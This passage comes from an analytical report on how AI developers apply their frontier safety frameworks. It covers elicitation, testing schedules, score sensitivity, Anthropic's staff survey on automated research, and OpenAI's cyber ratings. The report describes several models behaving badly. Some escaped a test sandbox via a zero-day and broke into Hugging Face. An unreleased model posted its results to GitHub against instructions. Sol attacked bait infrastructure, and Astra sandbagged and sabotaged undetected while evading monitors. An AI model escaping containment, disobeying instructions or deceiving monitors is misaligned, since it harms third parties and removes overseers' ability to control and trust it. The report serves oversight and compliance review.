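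Two months later, the company changed the clause. In version 3.0, the reason for reassessing a stronger model was that it could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) makes this a second condition for reassessment, so Google can now accept that a gain is material and still decide that the full assessment is unnecessary. The revision is also stricter in one respect, because Google now carries out a "material capability change assessment", which draws on general benchmark scores, after a round of post-training (the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour). If Google had assessed Deep Think this way and kept the record, a reviewer could have asked for it.

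### How much effort is enough

When people still believed that the new Deep Think ran on the old model, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that critics had missed the real problem, which was that a model's ability depends on how much computing power the user spends on each answer. He said that anyone willing to build the right software could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. Brown proposed that developers estimate what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of computing power and a very good scaffold. A new mode would then seldom change the safety assessment, because the original tests would have covered it.

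Zvi partly agreed. If outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, he argued, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at its release; if they could not, the new mode needed its own tests. In both cases, a test with strong elicitation was needed. He added that making such a scaffold easy to use increases the danger, since working out how to spend the $1,000 well is a large part of the difficulty.

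Assessors have so much discretion over elicitation because it has no natural end. A team can always allow more attempts, longer reasoning or better tools, and each improvement costs money. The Deep Think preview scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro but cost 100 times as much. The frameworks give assessors little guidance on when to stop. Google says that it will "seek to" apply appropriate scaffolding, and it added computing power to this commitment in version 3.1. OpenAI's promise to use the most capable settings is firmer, but "best available scaffolds" could mean the best that the test team already has or the best that it could build in a month.

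The assessor must also choose how to compare results that cost different amounts. Google found that, accounting for cost, Deep Think did considerably worse than the standard mode on cybersecurity. That comparison suits criminals on a tight budget, but a hostile government would care more about the best result at any price. Google also reported that results with heavy spending did not suggest greater ability. A reviewer should look for both comparisons, since a developer that gave only the first could hide a dangerous but expensive ability.

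In version 3.0, Google acknowledged that others may put much more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers do, so the tests need to be conservative. It made an exception for AI research, where it did not expect anyone to try much harder than Google, and said it might consider evidence of its own progress rather than rely on test scores alone. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the judgment depend on internal information that outsiders cannot check.

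### How long testers had

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 suggested that some testers had very little time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The company said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

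OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. A computer can run thousands of written questions overnight, so a shorter schedule does not necessarily reduce the number of tests. But automation does not help much with laboratory studies, in which people need time to do the work, or with elicitation, in which testers learn from one attempt how to improve the next. A short schedule therefore tends to weaken the tests meant to resolve doubtful cases, while leaving the automated ones intact. A short schedule is a deviation only if the framework sets a minimum period or the team had to drop promised work. To find out, a reviewer can compare the plan with the run logs and look for tests that began late, stopped early or changed method in the last few days.

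Outsiders could not easily make this comparison at the time, because several reports also came out late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but a week later the company still had not published one. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card. Until a report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has finished testing, though a late report is not evidence that a test was not run.

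Publication has become faster since then, at least for two models. The new Deep Think's results came a week late, and GPT-6 Astra's safety overview came out with the model. Anthropic's longer interval between tests should also make testing less rushed, but none of this shows how many days testers now get.

### How far method alone can move a score

A team that runs the right test on the right model at the right time can still greatly influence the result. Gringras tested six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks measured social bias, belief in common misconceptions, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which produced 60,112 scored responses in total.

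Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and then combined the answers. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%.

The loss arose partly because the model usually no longer saw the answer options once the scaffold had split a multiple-choice question into parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models, which recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the models but none of it for Llama 4.

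Gringras then tested the effect of format directly, using multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions. Five models answered each version in two ways, producing 4,400 responses.

| Test | Desired answers, multiple choice | Desired answers, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |
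| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on facts about AI, where the difference could easily be chance. The models looked safer but less knowledgeable on the open-ended questions. The scoring also differed, with a program extracting the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judging the open-ended ones, so the gaps do not show that the models behaved more safely in one format. The scoring difference hardly weakens the finding for a compliance reviewer, because a developer that changes the format usually has to change the scoring as well.

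Gringras did not test knowledge of weapons or the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The closest comparison is general knowledge, where some of the gap comes from questions that made little sense without their answer options. Leaving out three such questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly. Another limitation is that Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to build most of the testing software. Without Opus, the effect of map-reduce remained but fell to 5.6 points.

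One of Gringras's smaller experiments tested chain-of-thought prompting, which Anthropic had left out. Asking five models to reason step by step changed their scores on 200 questions by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. This is only weak evidence for Anthropic's view that it had not missed much, because Gringras tested newer models and did not use long autonomous tasks, where planning probably matters more.

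Gringras also kept an honest record, registering a plan in advance and publishing a log of nine differences from it, four of which were later resolved. One unresolved difference was a configuration error that limited all answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), although the plan allowed 2,048 for scaffolds. On the refusal tests, 42% of the Gemini responses with detailed logs ended with a call of at least 1,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut many of them short. If so many answers came close to the limit in a test of dangerous ability, a reviewer should suspect that the model could have done better.

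### Worked example: when the format decides

Suppose a developer promises a laboratory study for any model that scores at least 80% on a test of biological knowledge, but does not specify the test's format. If its model gets the same scores as the average on the general-knowledge test above, the developer has to run the study if it uses the multiple-choice form (85.4%) but not if it uses the open-ended form (76.2%). Whether the study is required depends on the format for any cut-off between these two scores. With the same 9.2-point gap, a model would have to score at least 89.2% in multiple-choice form to reach 80% in both.

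On a safety test, where a high score is good, the effect can be reversed. The next table applies an invented rule to the scores Gringras measured. Under this rule, a model must resist sycophancy in at least 50% of its answers.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Meets the 50% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | In both formats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | Only open-ended |
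| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | Only open-ended |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | In neither |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | In neither |

One model meets the rule in multiple-choice form and three do in open-ended form. The best-scoring model also changes with the format. Each score comes from 70 questions that the model answered twice, so the margin of error is at least 8 points either way. Mistral's 53.6% might therefore be a failure, but chance is very unlikely to explain Opus's 33-point gap.

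An open-ended test is more realistic, because someone seeking help with a weapon would ask open questions. But a model that picks the correct answer from four options may also produce it after a few attempts or with better prompting, so the multiple-choice result is a useful warning. A cautious developer could run both tests and order the laboratory study if either score reaches 80%, though this would cause more false alarms.

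The developer should choose whichever rule it prefers before anyone sees a score. Suppose a team reached 85% on multiple-choice questions and then switched to open-ended ones. It might not have broken the framework, which never specified a format, but it would have chosen the format after learning which one avoided the study.

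## Judging a threshold when tests no longer decide it

A team can run every promised test properly and still not learn whether its model has crossed a threshold, because many capability tests can show only that a model is below it. For example, a model that cannot speed up a small training program cannot replace an AI researcher, but one that can may still fail at the longer, messier work that the threshold describes. Once every new model scores high on such a test, the developer has to decide in some other way.

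When tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer must choose whom to ask, how to word the question, how much doubt is compatible with a "no", and what to do if doubt remains. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is a good case to study because both the company and METR published detailed accounts of it.

### The tests Opus 4.6 had outgrown

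At the time of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a model crossed the company's threshold for automated research if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The card reports some results as averages and others as the best of many attempts.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.6 | Reached the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems that take over an hour | 22.5 of 45 | 21.24 | No |
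| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold | Yes |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | 4× | 34× | Yes |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 | No |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.8% | No |
| Mixed research tasks | 0.6 | 0.612 | Yes |

The model narrowly missed the cut-off on the software problems, which belong to an easier checkpoint below the research threshold, but passed most of the harder tests. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already passed the mixed research tasks with a score of 0.604. In its summary of the first research suite, Anthropic lists forecasting as the only task below the cut-off, but its detailed results put the compiler task below it too. A reviewer who read only the summary would miss the compiler result, which supports the company's conclusion.

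The 427× speed-up is the most worrying result. Anthropic estimates that a 300× speed-up represents about 40 hours of expert work, and the model passed this mark only with the experimental scaffold. The company inferred that current tools may limit performance more than the model itself does.

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped rule out the threshold. It based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

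### Sixteen colleagues

The main question was whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, for example that the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic summarised the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

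Survey results also depend on who is asked. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, however, that people with little experience of a model are poor judges of it. The new group estimated a median productivity gain of 100%, which Anthropic called more modest than in previous surveys. The change of respondents could explain the drop, so the drop is not evidence that the model was weaker.

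Anthropic had not set in advance how many yes answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote only that it would expect "many", from most or all parts of the company. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi asked how many would have forced Anthropic to act. Five of the 16 answers were yes, nearly a third, and without a number set beforehand nobody can show that this was too few to cross the threshold.

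### What METR objected to

METR reviewed the Risk Report's section on automated research and development (R&D). It saw the survey questions and other unpublished material, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication of the review.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the range of possible answers as a bigger problem than the number of respondents. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 49%. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, especially what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. Its own randomised trials with software developers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work.

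METR considered the framing a smaller problem. Respondents saw the safety level in question named in the survey's title and read in the first sentence that their answers would be a main input on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. All of this could have nudged them towards answering "unlikely". METR also classed the small sample and the follow-ups as minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The blogger thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes.

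Even friendly follow-ups can distort the result if only respondents who gave one of the answers get them. If a fifth of all respondents had misread the question, about two of the eleven who answered "unlikely" would have misread it, but Anthropic did not report checking those eleven answers.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but a missing answer should not be counted as a no. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review and proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. On 8 May, METR published this review with an updated one, which omits the issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also expected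 Anthropic to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word the report had omitted.

Even a perfect survey would face two further objections. First, AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought the proxy was probably right, but was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

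Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. In March, when METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by the same model, its confidence had also rested partly on weeks of uneventful public use. Public use is good evidence about the model, but no developer has it on the day of release. METR's agreement therefore does little to show that Anthropic knew enough when it made the decision.

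### The arithmetic of a small survey

Suppose that Anthropic had picked its 16 respondents at random and that all of them had said no. If a share q of all technical staff would have said yes, the chance of getting 16 noes is (1 − q)¹⁶. This chance is 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 0.17. At the usual 95% confidence level, even a unanimous survey is therefore compatible with about 17% of the staff disagreeing. The bound depends heavily on how one counts the five doubtful answers:

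| Way of counting | Yes answers | Share of staff who might say yes (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone said no in the end | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leave out the person who never answered | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Count that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Use the first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Anthropic chose its respondents deliberately rather than at random, so these figures are only a rough guide. It could also have asked more people. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the company, which had about 3,000 employees, surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025 for a study of how AI was changing their work. If 132 randomly chosen people had all said no, the upper bound on the share who would say yes would have been about 2%.

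A larger sample would show more precisely how many staff would say yes, but not whether they were right. Suppose every respondent thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher. All of them would answer "unlikely", and the company could report a unanimous result. In the earlier example, the public wanted the developer to declare a threshold crossed once the probability reached 0.05, but the developer did so only once it reached 0.5. The survey's lowest answer, "unlikely", covers that entire range.

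Respondents can also all be wrong for the same reason. As an invented example, suppose that before the survey Anthropic thought there was a 30% chance the model was over the threshold. Everyone would say no if it was not, but there is a 20% chance that everyone would also say no if it was, perhaps because nobody had used the best scaffold. After a unanimous no, the probability that the model is over the threshold is (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.08. The survey has lowered the probability, but it is still above the public's 0.05. Asking 132 people would not reduce it further if they all had the same blind spot. This worry is realistic. In discussing the survey, thezvi hoped that the respondents had known about the experimental scaffold that more than doubled the model's performance on low-level code.

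### Who has to prove what

A developer can adopt one of two rules: apply stronger safeguards unless it has ruled out the dangerous ability, or apply them only once it has established that the model has the ability. When tests saturate, the first rule triggers stronger safeguards, because the developer has lost its best means of ruling the ability out. Under the second, safeguards stay the same until someone proves that the model has the ability.

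The blogger thezvi argues for the first rule, under which even a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold meant Anthropic should have treated it as crossed. The blogger quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought that relying on the survey went against the spirit of Anthropic's original policy, which would probably have required the company to pause development. Yet thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model, and found it plausible that Opus 4.6 was close to the threshold but not over it. The blogger's objection was that the same process could not be trusted with a stronger model.

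Anthropic had followed the first rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use an unguarded Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's cut-off was 2.8 times, or 70%. But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way (50% to 76%), so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the cut-off.

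The other evidence was mixed too. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but every plan in the trial contained critical failures. Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for its third level of safeguards and applied those safeguards without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. It kept weaker protections for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42% in the same trial. Even the top of that model's range, 53%, was well short of 70%.

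Anthropic describes its treatment of Opus 4.6 as similarly cautious. If the model had crossed the research threshold, the policy would have required third-level security, already in place, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic wrote this case anyway, as its *Sabotage Risk Report*, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment about the model's abilities. The disputed survey therefore made little practical difference, except perhaps to timing, since the report came out shortly after the release. This also weakens Barnett's point about a halt, at least under the version of the policy then in force.

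Anthropic was less cautious about the next threshold for biological weapons. It admitted in the card to "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether Opus 4.6 had reached it, but released the model under the third level of safeguards, not the fourth. One likely reason is cost, and a developer that takes precautions only when they are cheap will have the weakest protection against the most serious dangers. When Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, it said the third level had been feasible at reasonable cost, but the safeguards it had once envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

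Precaution can also make it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the biological question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

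### Later judgments in 2026

Anthropic has since relied even more on its own experience of using its models. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, it concluded "with less confidence than for any prior model" that the model had not crossed the research threshold, which it had redefined by then. It reached this conclusion mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to outsiders.

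In the middle of the year, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as well below its human engineers and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. It was less sure about biology. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

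In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, up from very low in the February report. According to a Benzinga story carried by Webull, Anthropic reported that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems. The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, though it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, adds that the company saw signs that its models' ability to conduct research was accelerating.

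Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, draws on several kinds of evidence about automated research, including the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of acceleration, the trend in general ability and outside testing. This is an improvement on a single survey because separate sources are less likely to share the same mistake, though Anthropic still produces most of the evidence. A steady trend does not show that a model is below a fixed level of ability, such as that of a junior researcher, because a model that improves as expected can still reach that level. It is better evidence under the newer definition, which is about AI progress speeding up.

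The same card shows how a high score on a saturated test can stop serving as a warning. In a test of its ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured influence on simulated people. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they would apply to almost any high score on this test, so Anthropic could have learned much only from a low one. A reviewer should ask what the company did next. It had responded to earlier inconclusive evidence about Opus 4 by strengthening safeguards.

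### Cut-offs or expert judgment

A cut-off that a developer publishes before testing is easy to check and leaves less room for discretion, but experts still have to choose the number and can change their minds. In another biology trial, experts used Claude to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had planned to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, as an important warning. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the outcome. If a group using a later model averaged 3, that would trigger the old warning but not the new one.

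Experts judging a model notice things that no test measures. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of context in large bodies of code. The company also found many real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. For a threshold that requires *full* automation, such failures are better evidence than most of the scores in the table, unless better tools would quickly remove them. But outsiders can neither repeat the experts' judgment nor easily challenge it, and the experts work for the company that wants to release the model.

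Developers can reduce this problem by setting the procedure in advance, even when they cannot set a score. Before a survey, a developer could record whom it will ask, what exact wording it will use, how it will treat missing answers, and whether it will follow up with everyone or no one. METR recommends using neutral wording and a larger sample, and either offering an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter their own percentage. It also suggests tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency or spending on research inputs.

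Asking for percentages would also let a developer set a trigger for stronger safeguards, such as an average answer above 5%. If 14 respondents say 1% and two say 40%, the average is 5.9% and the safeguards apply. In Anthropic's survey, all 16 would have answered "unlikely". The developer would have to commit to using the average before seeing the answers, because it could otherwise choose the median, which is only 1% here, and avoid the safeguards. It would also have to accept some false alarms, since two pessimists among 16 would be enough to trigger the safeguards.

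## Disputes over which safeguards a result requires

After a developer has rated a model, it still has to decide which safeguards the rating requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards for each rating in a table. A High rating for biology mainly requires OpenAI to meet a "High" standard of security and to have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A High rating for cybersecurity requires both of these and, for "large-scale internal deployment", "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". (A misaligned model acts in ways its developer did not intend.) A Critical rating requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

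People who agree on a rating can still disagree about which safeguards it requires. A reviewer can test a disputed reading of a clause against its plain wording, the harm its drafters wanted to prevent, and how the developer applied it to earlier models. The reviewer can also check whether the developer announced its reading before testing, since a developer that waits until release day may have chosen the reading to suit the result.

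### GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) bases the rating on three tests, one for each skill the company had found in past attacks that did severe harm: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. Every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and in the test of whole attacks it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones. It still applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was High.

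Most of the safeguards in the system card address misuse. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and checking the identity of some of them. To guard against misalignment, OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on its safeguards for internal deployment. In a note in the card, OpenAI explained that it thought it did not need such a report because it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

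*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, and that OpenAI denied this. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. According to Gallagher, who writes from the Midas Project's side, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed.

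The wording favours the critics. "In conjunction with" appears in the table's risk column, but the safeguards column contains no such condition. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, whose "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity duty also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that entry. OpenAI could reply that the autonomy entry gives only a potential response, while the cybersecurity entry creates a firm duty.

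OpenAI's reading is stronger when judged by the requirement's purpose. The risk column describes a model that gets past sandboxes or monitoring and so undermines OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. A model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to manage this. But OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on the judgment of internal experts and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The 2025 version of the framework had made autonomy a "research category", which OpenAI studies but does not track with formal thresholds. thezvi strongly objected to this change at the time in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because autonomy was emerging rapidly.

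OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The system card contains evidence both ways. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, while the security firm Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a demanding test of multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own interpretation.

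No earlier model had been rated High in cybersecurity, so earlier practice cannot settle the dispute. The timing counts against OpenAI, because it explained its reading of the clause on the day of the release and left the correction to future versions of the framework. If it had added the same explanation to the framework a day earlier, it would have changed the requirement before the release, and there would have been no deviation. A reviewer should probably record a deviation, while noting that OpenAI had a reasonable argument about the clause's purpose.

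### The break-in at Hugging Face

The dispute became more serious in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the version of Sol in the test had no guardrails.

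OpenAI had rated Sol as High. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models seemed to meet the Critical definition, which would require OpenAI to halt development. A model can meet that definition in either of two ways, and it was unclear whether these models met some parts of each.

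| Route | Part of the definition | Evidence from the break-in | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Working zero-day exploits | The models used at least one | Little |
| Exploits | "of all severity levels" | The exploits got the models out of the test environment | They may not have given deep control of an operating system |
| Exploits | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The models got through the defences of two companies | Two may not be "many", and neither system may be "critical" |
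| Exploits | No human intervention | The models worked alone over a weekend | Little |
| Strategies | New strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets | The models planned and carried out an attack on another company | It is unclear how well defended Hugging Face was |
| Strategies | "given only a high level desired goal" | Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face | The test's instructions may have given them more than a general goal |

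Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged the doubt about severity. The critics have a better case on the second route, which does not require exploits of every severity or success against many systems. OpenAI cannot rely much on the word "novel" either, because the framework gives attacks using new zero-days as an example of novel operations.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead. On 7 August, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High. It did not name the more capable model that took part in the break-in, although the critics' argument was strongest for that model.

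OpenAI nevertheless took some of the steps a halt would have required. It stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these activities one by one under stricter controls. OpenAI said later in August that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A full halt would have covered other kinds of development too. OpenAI presented the pause as time to strengthen its defences and did not say that the framework required it.

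Johnston also returned to the February dispute. The models in the break-in had reportedly operated on their own for days, so the misalignment safeguards seemed to be required even on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI disclosed in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's one remaining defence was that a test is not the "large-scale internal deployment" mentioned in the clause.

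That defence would not work for another incident that Transformer describes. OpenAI staff were already using an unreleased model when it found a way onto the internet and posted its test results on the code-sharing site GitHub, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and redeployed it internally, but did not disclose the incident for at least ten weeks. Whether the clause applied would depend on the model's cybersecurity rating and on how widely staff used it.

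### Astra and the duty to halt

GPT-6 Astra, which took no part in the break-in, gave OpenAI its first Critical rating.

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Began pausing Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Still had many workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
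| 28 August | No new rating | Restarted a large training run for future versions |
| 1 September | Critical | Described the safeguards that such a model needs |
| 3 September | Critical | Released the model |

The evidence for the rating was stronger than in July. OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because some answers might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra found and used two zero-days during that test. In expert-led studies, the model also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of it. This removes much of the doubt about severity. OpenAI's announcement describes only one browser and one operating system, so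 the company seems to have interpreted "many" cautiously or relied on results it did not publish.

The April 2025 version of the framework apparently still applied, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the promised rewrite as still in progress in August.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, so whether it complied depends on when the duty to halt began and ended. It could argue that the duty began only on 1 September, when it rated the model Critical. Its earlier practice weakens this argument. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was High. By the same standard, Astra was Critical from 7 August.

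A better defence is that OpenAI's duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI had to halt only until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, and on 7 August it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted model weights. If that list was the specification, the duty lasted less than a day. But OpenAI did not publicly set out what Critical safeguards have to achieve until 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run. It may have had an internal standard earlier, so a reviewer should ask for a dated copy.

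OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance uses almost the same definition for its third tier of cyber risk. But its sections on tiers and safeguards have no equivalent of the halt, and they allow OpenAI to continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### Whether the safeguards were enough

Ending the halt was not enough to comply, because OpenAI also had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development and before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI therefore kept to the reading it had announced in February, but this time safeguards were required under that reading.

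The framework lists several arguments a developer can make that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. The simplest is that the model can't act on its own, but OpenAI could no longer make that argument for Astra. It had to rely mainly on the model's good behaviour, on monitoring and on restricting what the model could reach.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour was encouraging. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left nearby security infrastructure as bait. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that not failing in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

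Monitoring had improved considerably since February. Automated monitors now checked Astra whenever it used tools, and for the most serious alerts OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient overall. The framework sets no maximum failure rate for monitors, so an outsider who questions this judgment would struggle to prove that it broke a rule.

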